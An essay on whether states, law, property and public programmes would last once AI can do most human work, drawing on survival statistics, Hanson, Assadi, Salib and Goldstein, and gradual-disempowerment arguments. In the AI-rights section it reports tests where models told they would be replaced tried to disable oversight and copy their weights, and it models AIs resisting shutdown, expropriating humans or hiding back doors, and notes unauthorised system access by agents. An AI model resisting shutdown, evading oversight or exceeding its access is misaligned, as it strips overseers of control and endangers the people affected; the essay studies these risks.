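# The durability of human institutions in the age of AI

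## What it means for an institution to last

States, constitutions, courts and pension schemes often outlive the people who set them up, and people plan their lives on the assumption that these institutions will last. A worker who starts paying into a pension at twenty-five is counting on officials who, in many cases, have not been born yet. Progress in artificial intelligence has put that assumption in question. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Institutions have so far depended on people to staff the offices, pay the taxes, fight the wars and judge the cases. If power moved toward AI systems, or toward the companies that run them, those institutions might persist, adapt or give way to something else. Writers disagree about which, partly because they mean different things by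 an institution lasting.

### Rules, roles and layers

The economist Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". This includes money, language and table manners as well as law, and Hodgson counts firms too. North (1993), in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, instead calls institutions the rules of the game and treats firms, parties and universities as organisations, which are the players. Sociologists tend to stress roles, such as judge or tax inspector, which stay the same while the people who hold them change. The definition used here borrows from all three: an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that people, and the organisations they form, expect one another to follow.

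Hodgson points out that a law everybody ignores is not a rule in this sense, because nobody expects others to follow it. A new law becomes a rule only once enforcement has made compliance customary. After that, the institution largely sustains itself, because people form habits by following the rule, and those habits give everyone reason to expect it to hold. A rule can last this way without being a good one. North thought that people with the bargaining power to write formal rules usually write them in their own interest, which suggests that if bargaining power shifted, the pressure for new rules would come from those who gained it.

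A country's institutions come in at least four layers, which can end at different times. The outermost is the state, which *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes as a set of central institutions that extract resources by coercion from the population of a bounded territory and impose rules on it. The second is the constitution, the basic rules about who may hold power and how they may use it. The third is ordinary law, which a legislature can change by its normal procedure. The fourth is programmes, the standing schemes through which officials provide benefits or services, such as old-age pensions and unemployment insurance.

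An institution can outlive the political system that created it. Napoleon's government enacted the French Civil Code in 1804, and the code, much amended, is still in force after kings, emperors and four republics. A political system can also outlive the institutions within it, since a parliament can abolish a benefit without changing the constitution. A claim that "our institutions will survive AI" may therefore be true of the state but not of its pension system.

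Even within one layer, deciding what counts as an end takes some judgement. Kemp gathered start and end dates for more than 440 states over about 5,000 years. An end date in his dataset may mark the full collapse of a society's institutions, a change of political form such as Rome's passage from republic to empire, or the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. Many of the dates stand for processes that took decades. A historian who counted only outright collapse as an end would get longer lifespans from the same history.

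### Surviving in name and surviving in function

An institution survives in name if it keeps its title, offices and legal form, and in function if it still does for people what its founders set it up to do.

The British monarchy shows that an institution can keep its form after losing one of its functions. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, but the last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne, in 1708. The office and the ceremony survive, but the monarchy no longer works as a check on Parliament. Hodgson argues that the monarchy still exists when the whole royal family is asleep, because an institution consists of powers and rules rather than observed behaviour, but that powers may lapse if nobody exercises them often enough. It is hard to tell whether an unused power has lapsed until somebody tries to use it.

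An institution's function can also outlive its name. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) counted a listed company as dead in the year it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. Many of the merged firms carried on in some form inside their new owners.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* distinguishes what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence, which helps explain how an institution can keep its name but lose its function without anyone noticing. The US Supreme Court is made up of judges, but it lasts because American citizens are willing to accept its authority. That willingness can fade without changing who sits on the court, at least for a while, so a full bench is weak evidence that a court's rulings still settle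 disputes.

### The arrangements that AI has brought

Beside these old institutions stands a group of much younger things. An AI-era arrangement is a rule, body, pledge or decision system created to govern AI, or one that governs people by means of AI. The main kinds are:

- company safety policies, in which a developer sets out the tests it will run on its models and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous;
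- voluntary pledges, which companies or governments make together and no court enforces;
- government bodies that test or supervise AI, and statutes on AI;
- automated administration, where a public agency uses software to decide, or help decide, matters such as who receives a benefit or whom to investigate for fraud.

Automated administration uses AI to govern, whereas the other items on the list concern how AI is governed. It is included because it can take over a function that human officials used to perform while the agency keeps its name.

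Some of these are probably not institutions yet. By Hodgson's test, a pledge becomes an institution only when people expect the signatories to keep it. That expectation takes time to form, and it requires some occasion when keeping the pledge is inconvenient. Some arrangements may end before then.

### Hazard rates, half-lives and cases still alive

Comparing how long constitutions and company policies last requires a common measure. The usual measures come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies lifespans. The hazard rate is the chance that an institution that still exists will end within the next year. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a starting group of institutions to end.

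The arithmetic is simplest when the hazard rate, written λ, stays the same at every age. The share of the group still in existence after t years is then

S(t) = exp(−λt)

and setting that share to one half and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ.

(Strictly, λ is a continuous rate and the chance of ending within a year is 1 − exp(−λ). At a few per cent a year the two are nearly the same.)

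In a large enough group of institutions, luck alone produces some very old survivors. In an invented group of 1,000 government agencies, all founded in the same year and each with a hazard rate of 2% a year, the half-life is 0.69 / 0.02, or about 35 years. About 368 agencies remain after 50 years, 135 after 100 years, and 18 after 200 years. Those 18 were no sturdier than the 982 that had gone, because every agency had the same hazard rate, though people would probably still look for the secret of their success.

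Real data, unlike the invented group, include censored cases, which are those still alive when the study ends. The researcher knows only their minimum lifespan. Leaving them out makes lifespans look shorter than they are, because the remaining cases are all ones that died before the study ended.

Leaving out survivors can considerably understate how long institutions last. Daepp and colleagues had records of 26,561 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009, about a quarter of them censored. Using only companies whose whole lives fell inside the period, they estimated a hazard rate of 0.099 a year, or a half-life of 7 years. When they included the censored companies and divided the number of deaths by the total number of years all the companies had lived, the rate fell to 0.058 and the half-life rose to almost 12 years. Two other methods that include the survivors gave half-lives between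 10 and 11 years.

This problem is extreme for young arrangements. For twenty AI rules that are all two years old and still in force, the same division would give a hazard rate of zero, which is not credible.

### Whether age is a good sign

Suppose a country has a 200-year-old constitution and a two-year-old statute on AI. Whether the constitution is more likely to survive the next fifty years, as most people would expect, depends on whether the hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises with age.

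The risk that an institution will end may rise with age, as the risk of death does for people in later life. Daepp and colleagues summarise two reasons from research on companies why organisations might age this way: old firms accumulate rules and outdated relationships that make change difficult, and firms that have adapted closely to one environment suffer when it shifts. If the same were true of institutions, the constitution's 200 years would be a reason to doubt that it will last, especially if AI changed its environment.

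An institution's hazard, or risk of ending, may stay constant as it ages. Its age then doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Hazards can differ between institutions, but if a constitution and a statute both faced a constant 2% a year, each would have a 37% chance of lasting another fifty years. Daepp and colleagues found a roughly constant hazard among listed companies, and Kemp reports an earlier study that found the same among ancient empires.

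The rate at which institutions end may instead fall as they age. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted long to last longer still. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) separates a broad version, in which expected remaining life grows with age, from narrow versions, in which some measure of remaining life equals present age. If that measure is the median, something of age a has a chance of a / t of reaching age t. The 200-year-old constitution would then have a 200 in 250 chance, or 80%, of lasting another fifty years, and the two-year-old statute a 2 in 52 chance, or about 4%.

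The three patterns therefore lead to quite different advice about the same pair of institutions. Ord shows that a falling hazard rate does not necessarily mean that institutions grow stronger by surviving shocks. If half of the 1,000 agencies described earlier are fragile, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, and half are sturdy, with a rate of 1%, the average starts at 5.5%. After thirty years, about 25 fragile agencies and 370 sturdy ones are left. No agency has changed, but the average has dropped to 1.6% because most of the fragile ones have gone.

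The same thing happens to an observer's estimate for a single institution whose hazard rate is unknown, because each year of survival is evidence that the rate is low. Ord models this with an old rule of Laplace's. If every rate is equally plausible at the outset, an institution that has survived n years has a 1 / (n + 2) chance of ending in the next year. That is about 0.5% for the constitution and 25% for the statute. Our estimate of an institution's remaining life can go up even while the institution gets weaker every year, provided that its hazard does not rise too steeply. Ord's mathematics allows a hazard that rises as a power of time, but not one that rises exponentially, as the human risk of death does in old age.

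The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed that if we come upon something at a random moment in its life, we can be 95% confident that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. That gives the constitution between five and 7,800 more years, and the statute between just under three weeks and 78 years. According to Ord, such ranges have held up surprisingly well for Broadway plays and world leaders, but they are too wide to tell us much about how long an institution will last. Ord thinks age gives a good starting estimate when we know almost nothing else, but may do worse than other methods once we know more.

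AI may also make an institution's age a less reliable guide to how long it will last. Ord warns that estimates that rely on extremely long lifespans can fail if some new phenomenon cuts those lifespans short. A constitution's survival for two hundred years is some evidence of how it withstands wars, depressions and bad governments, but much weaker evidence of how it would fare if the state no longer needed many people to run it, because no constitution has yet been through that.

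### Four expectations about AI

Some writers expect law to persist because AI systems would need law and property to deal with one another, and so would have reason to keep the rules that also protect people. In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Hanson compares the human position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with a stake in property law would have reason not to undermine it.

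Others expect institutions to keep their names but lose their function. Governments and firms would have less reason to serve people as AI replaced the work and support they need from them, and this could happen without anyone abolishing a parliament or a court.

States might tax, regulate and use AI as they did earlier technologies, or they might give way to the companies that run it, which could gain powers we now associate with governments.

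A final worry is that AI could keep institutions from changing by replacing the human enforcers who might tire, retire or change sides. A bad regime could then last far longer than any in history, since the people living under it would have lost the usual ways to remove it.

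## The case that law and property would persist because AI systems need them too

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want, and most chose weak ones that people could easily kill. AI specialists he met at a workshop were happy to have powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots hold the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups. He argued that people who had to leave their country would look for one where others valued their skills, goods were cheap and the law limited theft and violence. They would not look for a country whose inhabitants were stupid and sickly, or choose one by reading surveys of its inhabitants' values.

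Hanson argued that as long as robots are not much more capable than people, humans should want able, law-abiding robots to trade with. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to offer and will be more like pensioners who move abroad and live on their savings. Such pensioners mainly need the locals to respect their property. They can tolerate neighbours whose values they find strange if those neighbours trade for what they want.

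Hanson thought law could protect humans in this later period if robots relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Robots would lose little by dropping a special law to protect humans, but would find it much harder to give up the law that settled their own disputes.

Hanson's readers objected that the robots might exterminate everyone. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson replied by asking why people today do not exterminate pensioners. Organising the attack would take the rest of society some effort. It would also make a second attack easier to organise, so everyone else would have reason to fear being next. Because pensioners live among other people, they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or propose a different victim. Many people also love them or do business with them. Hanson thought robots would have no more reason to exterminate humans, so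 long as they gained power gradually and peacefully, kept the law at each step and stayed well integrated into society.

These conditions are hard to meet. Hanson himself warned that it might be especially unwise to treat digital minds as property, which is how the law treats AI systems now. In 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation on several occasions, so nobody can assume they will respect the law unless developers find a reliable way to train them to.

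### Why theft from humans might worry every owner

Assadi bases a general account of property on the fear of being next. He treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to, much as drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion of wealth not owned by the federal government. The other forty-nine states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would easily win any civil war that followed. He thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but more because seizing the wealth would damage trust. Owners elsewhere would wonder whether their own state was next. People would work and invest less, and those who took the wealth would find little to buy with it. He also cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918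 to 1921, under which the government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade, until Lenin retreated from it. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of the economic ruin came from the attack on property.

An AI that owned assets would have the same worry. If a coalition of AIs seized everything that humans owned, each member would know that a strong enough coalition takes property, and that the next one might exclude it. Assadi thinks this worry would restrain AIs even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely on their investments. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that AIs with legal title to their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and computing resources would value the law partly as protection against one another.

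Assadi accepts that the argument fails if AIs would gain more from another focal point than they would lose by switching to it. One alternative is that a single AI owns everything. An AI able to defeat everybody else on its own would not need anyone's trust. Such an AI could emerge if AI systems improved their own software so quickly that one left the rest behind. Assadi puts the chance of such a software explosion at 5–10%, partly because chip supply could not grow fast enough to keep up. This is a personal judgement, and he calls the data on returns to AI research extremely noisy.

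AIs might also protect only those who can coordinate at a superhuman level. If AIs could make perfectly reliable promises to one another, they would not need property law to stop them from robbing each other. Assadi doubts that they could make such promises. Even fully rational parties fail to agree when they hold private information or cannot bind their future selves. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

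Assadi adds that a large gap in ability does not usually lead to theft. Amazon, for example, does not rob the man selling ice cream on the beach. But the ice-cream seller lives under a state that can punish Amazon. Humans would need something with similar power over the AIs, and the only candidate in his account is the rest of the AIs, each acting to protect its own holdings.

AIs might also respect one another's property and exclude humans simply because they are humans. The boundary would be easy to see, so AIs that saw humans robbed might have little reason to fear for their own property. Assadi answers that most of the natural ways to divide the world have never led to a war, and that conflicts might be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. He would also give AIs rights to blur the boundary. Enslaved people who revolted have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately, and he fears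 that AIs without rights would have a similar reason to band together.

### How rights change the incentive to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They consider AIs of roughly human ability that can plan strategically and whose goals differ at least partly from their owners' goals. The company that owns such an AI has reason to switch it off and replace it with one that serves the company better. The AI has reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is off. It also has reason to disable police and governments, because they would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4, when told that systems with different goals would replace them, tried to disable their oversight and to copy what they took to be their own weights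 to other servers.

The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| AIs | Humans | Payoffs without AI rights (AIs / humans) | Payoffs with AI contract rights (AIs / humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
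| Attack | Keep the peace | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Keep the peace | Attack | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Keep the peace | Keep the peace | 3,000 / 3,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Without rights, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans keep the peace, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace too. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same holds for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

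A peace treaty would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue. Threats of punishment would not help either, since the AIs already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. This works in one version of the game, where humans exploit the AIs for a payoff of 3,500 and the AIs obey for 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from war. But the result is fragile and fails if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because the two sides then have only 3,999 to divide. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, so no division satisfies both.

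Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Each such bargain is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. In the model, every completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

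Contract rights change the last row of the table but not the first. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. The law can help create that trust. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the two sides' expectations could converge on it, which brings their argument close to Assadi's.

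Their result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount per trade is small enough. If each trade counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each adds up to 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At higher rates no number of trades is enough. With one trade a day, that limit comes to about 20% a year, which is easy to stay under, but with one trade a month it comes to about 0.7% a year. The fraction d can also stand for the chance that the other side will have nothing left to sell by the next trade.

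Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people think. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. An AI that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would lose money by doing bookkeeping that a person would do for $50 an hour. This assumes that AI labour is scarce. If a company could run another copy of the AI for $5 an hour, the person would have to charge less than that to get the work. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most powerful systems from their model because such systems might need nothing from humans. Assadi's version does not depend on AIs needing human labour, so it is more likely to protect people in what Hanson called their retirement.

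*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a different game, in which humans either trust an AGI or shut it down first. Peace is an equilibrium only if fighting would leave the AGI worse off than cooperating. If the AGI would do better by fighting, humans have reason to shut it down, even if it has so far done nothing wrong.

Salib and Goldstein supplement their game theory with research on trade and conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies that found the opposite. These findings are fair support for the idea that commerce gives people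 a reason to avoid violence, but they are weaker evidence about AIs, because the parties were all human and neither side was about to become far more capable than the other.

### Whether anyone would have time to change the rules

Some defenders of continuity rely more on the speed of events than on what AIs would want. They imagine that developers get AI to follow its instructions, which include serving its users and obeying the law. Company executives and officials, who are mostly rich and have good reason to keep the system that made them so, then ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely. Revolutions are always hard to organise, and there would be little time to design a new economic order and win support for it. So the post-AGI economy would grow out of the present one, with money, shares and legal titles still in use.

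Legal codes have outlived several changes of regime, so law and property could plausibly persist. But if AIs thought thousands of times faster than people, a year might hold as many political events as a century does now, including the kinds of coups and revolutions in which owners have lost their property. New technologies have also tended to bring new elites to power, and those elites have not always respected the claims of the old ones.

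The argument from continuity also does not settle who would give the AIs their instructions. A shareholder's title is worth something if the company's managers fear the courts. Managers whose AIs could outwit the courts might divide the gains among themselves, or among a small group that controlled the systems. Defenders reply that this would be hard to carry out, because staff could resign or alert the government, and rival companies could intervene. That seems right as long as a developer needs a large human staff and has competitors close behind. Defenders also admit that the argument does not apply if AI does not follow its instructions.

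### Sympathy or self-interest

Hanson and Assadi explain the safety of pensioners and Alaskans mainly by self-interest. But pensioners are also other people's parents, and most workers expect to become pensioners. If sympathy is the main reason these groups are safe, AIs that lacked it would have less reason to refrain from harming humans, and the long peace between strong and weak human groups would be little evidence of how AIs would behave.

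One way to separate the two explanations is to look at groups for whom the majority has little sympathy, such as criminals, unpopular minorities and foreigners in wartime. Governments have often taken such people's property, sometimes under cover of law. Yet a convicted thief usually keeps his house, and a burglar who robs him commits a crime. The law appears to protect disliked people, though less reliably than it protects popular ones. Most of these people also have relatives and friends who would object, so the test does not remove sympathy altogether.

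Assadi replies differently, noting that many hunter-gatherer groups used ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder to make successful hunters hand over their meat. If strong property rights came from human nature, these groups should have had them too. He concludes that such rights come from the need for large numbers of strangers to coordinate. These groups are good evidence that instinct alone does not produce property law, but they don't show that the law would hold among agents with no sympathy at all, since every society with property law so far has consisted of humans.

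### What happened when settlers met weaker peoples

Colonial history is a harder test, because settlers often had much more power than the people whose land they wanted and little sympathy for them. Hanson called the mass killing of one subgroup by another rare, and a commenter on *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* replied that the past two centuries had seen a great deal of genocide. Hanson had acknowledged in the post that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

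Assadi considers nineteenth-century Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation served the interests of those who carried it out. The Aboriginal Tasmanians had been cut off from the Australian mainland for about 12,000 years and had far simpler tools than the British settlers. The settlers killed many of them in a short war, and the colonial government removed the survivors to a penal settlement. In the early 1830s the government sent an intermediary, George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded most of the survivors to surrender, so Assadi oversimplifies in saying that the settlers had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. People of Aboriginal Tasmanian descent also still live in the state, although Assadi writes that the Tasmanians died out.

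He concludes that expropriation is most likely when a separate and very powerful society suddenly meets a weaker one. AIs that developed gradually inside human firms would be in a different position. The more slowly powerful AI arrives, the more Hanson's condition of integration would hold and the less humans would resemble the Tasmanians.

The removal of the Cherokees is more troubling for the argument, because they already had treaties with the federal government and had taken up the farming that Thomas Jefferson's administration urged on them. Under Andrew Jackson, the government broke with that policy and forced them off their land to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers out. He argues that the decision also hurt Americans, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust their offers and so made the wars that followed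 worse.

The cost he describes is real, but it arose in dealings with other Native peoples. His theory also predicts that owners in general should have felt less safe. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery in 1832, but there is little sign that these settlers or their neighbours saw the seizure as a threat to their own titles. White owners could tell whom the law protected and knew that they were included. If AIs distinguished as clearly between themselves and humans, they might steal from humans without alarming one another.

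Two things could still change the outcome. AIs might vary so much in ability and ownership that no AI could be sure whose property would lose protection next. Humans and AIs might also own so many assets jointly that nobody could take the human share without damaging the rest. Both conditions depend on how people build and deploy AI, and neither follows from AIs having property rights.

### Taking part of it, and taking it lawfully

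Assadi is right that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Mongols and the conquistadors left some property in the hands of the people they defeated, and some Indian royal houses kept lands through British rule until 1948. This is limited comfort for humans facing AI. A conqueror can leave a prince his estate while taking away his power to govern. A theory of why conquerors stop short of taking everything also doesn't establish how much they take, and modern governments tax a large share of national income without any collapse of trust in property. Human property could survive in name while most of the income from it went elsewhere.

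AIs might not need to break the law, because they may come to have a hand in making it. An AI with the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would be subject to the law and would use it to enforce its contracts. But AIs may also draft bills, advise legislators, decide cases or eventually vote. Hanson recognized the danger when he compared AI with migration, noting that natives of a democracy who admitted a great many immigrants might worry that the newcomers would vote to overturn the law under which the natives had prospered.

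Salib and Goldstein would give AIs private-law rights but think political rights are probably unnecessary. They add that property would make AIs easier to govern, because a court can fine an agent that has something to lose. But corporations have a good deal of influence on legislation without being able to vote, and North's point about bargaining power suggests that rich AIs would also find ways to press for rules that suited them.

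A lawful change need not alarm AIs in the way Assadi's argument requires. Suppose a legislature taxed all land at the rent a data centre would pay for it. The tax would treat every owner alike, so no AI would have reason to think property itself was in danger, but many people would have to sell their homes. Other landowners, including some AIs, might oppose the tax because they would have to pay it too, and humans who had invested early in AI companies might be able to afford it. People with only a house and a pension would depend on the state for protection. A constitution can require the state to pay compensation when it takes property, but a tax of this kind might not count as a taking, and people would need some leverage over the legislature to get it repealed.

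## The case that institutions would keep their names and lose their function

People can keep legal protection only if they have some leverage over the state that provides it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would lose this leverage as AI took over their work, even if every AI obeyed its owner and the law. Parliaments, courts and companies would carry on, and might look more efficient, but they would have less and less reason to do what people want.

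The argument rests on two reasons that large institutions serve people. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also cannot run without human work and human minds, so they have to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering. Its effects are easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern economy or state without it.

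### What keeps the economy, culture and the state responsive

An office worker can buy a coffee because other people grew, shipped and brewed it, and because the worker earns wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most production therefore serves people who earned their money by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. If AI could do nearly all of those too, income would go to the AI's owners, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers wanted.

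Firms would find it hard to resist replacing workers with AI. A person takes decades to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing it uses. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow rules on wages and safety when they hire people, but few similar obligations apply when they run software. Expectations could speed up the shift, since a student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays has less reason to become a radiologist, and a shortage of radiologists would push hospitals towards AI.

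Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer through shares or state benefits but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities are hard to afford.

Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human attention to survive. An ideology can harm its followers, but one that ruins its community tends to disappear along with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep an idea in circulation even if it benefited no one. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small precedent from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as "Sydney", a volatile and occasionally hostile character. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting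 could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case is weak evidence about a culture that could do without them.

States have needed citizens for money, force and administration. A government funded by taxes benefits from a healthy, educated workforce. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would produce a cruel result. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff the secret police. AI could provide the revenue, surveillance, weapons and paperwork instead. Governments that hesitated to use it this way would worry about falling behind rivals that did. The nearest existing parallel is oil states, whose governments can live on income that depends little on their citizens' work.

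Pensioners are an awkward case for this account. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments take care not to offend them, because they vote. If the vote alone gives them that much influence, people could lose their jobs to AI and still have influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that governments respect elections because they need the cooperation of workers and soldiers, and that pensioners benefit from this. It is hard to tell which explanation is right while every democracy still needs workers.

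### How failure in one spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can spread AI's influence to one another as well as keep one another in check. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, and regulators could limit what AI does to public debate. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway legislators and public attitudes, and AI companies with a much larger share of national income could do the same.

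A remedy can also shift the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue. If citizens ask officials to control AI-made propaganda, the officials gain power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state leaves policy more exposed to whatever AI systems have persuaded voters to believe.

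These examples show that checks can fail, but not that they would fail on balance. Many governments eventually taxed tobacco heavily and restricted its advertising, despite the industry's money. But this took decades, and it was brought about by doctors, journalists and campaigners, whose work AI might take over.

### From falling wage taxes to a parliament that no longer decides

An invented country can show how the steps might connect. Its government raises 100 units of tax a year, with 50 from wages, 30 from spending, and 20 from companies and property. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Wage taxes now bring in 10, spending taxes still bring in 30, and taxes on companies and property bring in 90, so total revenue rises to 130. Three AI companies pay 60 of the 130. Nearly all of the 30 from spending taxes comes from people spending their state benefits, so the three companies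 provide about 60% of the revenue that isn't the state's own money coming back.

A finance minister who let the schools decay would once have seen revenue eventually fall, but now revenue would barely change. A general strike would also disrupt little.

Parliament then debates a rise in benefits, funded by a higher tax on computing. The finance ministry's AI system forecasts that the companies would move their data centres abroad. The budget committee stopped hiring economists years ago and has no staff who can check the forecast, so it consults a second AI system, made by one of the three companies, which gives the same answer. Members withdraw the proposal. After a few more budgets like this, they stop making such proposals, and the vote becomes a formality. Elections still decide who sits in parliament but have little effect on what the state does. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect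 politicians to keep nominal power to decide but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them, and even what the existing law is.

Parliament keeps its legal power to raise the tax throughout, as the British monarch keeps the power to refuse a bill. For a while members could still use that power, because data centres are expensive to move and a new party could campaign on raising the tax despite the companies' threat to leave. The loss of that power in practice would last only if the companies really would leave, or if parliament lost control of the people and machines that enforce tax law. Falling wage-tax revenue makes a government less dependent on its citizens, but does not cause either by itself.

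### The intelligence curse and the power of capital

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. A country suffers from what economists call a resource curse when its mineral wealth leaves its government with little reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would have this effect on companies as well as governments. They expect firms to stop hiring juniors first and then to replace staff level by level up to the executives. This could happen without powerful people becoming any crueller, because they would get better returns from data centres than from schools.

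Drago and Laine are mainly concerned with what the people who control AI would do with it, so they care a great deal about how widely that control is spread. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the people at the top would stay in charge. An executive who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to a rival who let AI decide, and generals and ministers would face the same pressure. On this view, a country could divide ownership of AI equally among its citizens and still leave all of them with little say over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues also give culture a large role, because people whose beliefs AI has shaped may not want to take control back.

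Laine had already set out part of the argument in a 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Today, money does not reliably buy results. A billionaire who wants a great research laboratory has to identify good scientists and persuade them to join, and some will refuse at any price. If AI could do the research, the billionaire could buy more computing power instead. Talent would no longer be scarce, so talented people without money would lose their best route to wealth and influence. People who were rich when AI arrived might therefore keep their advantage for a very long time. Property law would still protect owners in such a society, even if parliament no longer did much for anyone else.

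Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that owners would be safe. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Laine's defenders could answer that the landowners held the wrong asset, and that a modern investor can buy shares in the new industry. This answer works only if AI companies sell shares to the public and their managers still answer to shareholders.

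### Whether AI in use today already weakens institutions

The arguments so far concern AI that can replace most human work. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) makes a separate claim about the AI that organisations already use, including chatbots, facial recognition and automated content moderation. It argues that AI damages civic institutions by eroding expertise, cutting short decision-making and isolating people from one another. It attributes this damage to AI working as its designers intended, rather than to misuse or bad owners.

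Expertise suffers whether the AI is right or wrong. When it is right, employees get less practice and have less to pass on to their successors. When it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistake. As AI improves, there should be fewer mistakes to repair, but the loss of practice could get worse, since people have less reason to practise when the system is more reliable.

Automated decisions can hide rules that people would otherwise question. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, not which rule the software applied or whether it made sense. Hartzog and Silbey also stress the value of people who refuse to go along. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not reporting what turned out to be a false alarm of American missiles. They think a machine in his place would have had no conscience and nothing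 to lose. A designer could program a machine to distrust such an alarm, but only if they anticipated the problem.

On isolation, they argue that people learn to handle disagreement by working with others, and that a flattering chatbot gives them no practice at it.

Each of these harms affects institutions that the two law professors care about. The rule of law needs rules that people can see and contest. Universities need scholars who pass on skills and take intellectual risks, and newspapers need staff who check facts. Democracy needs citizens who can tolerate people they disagree with.

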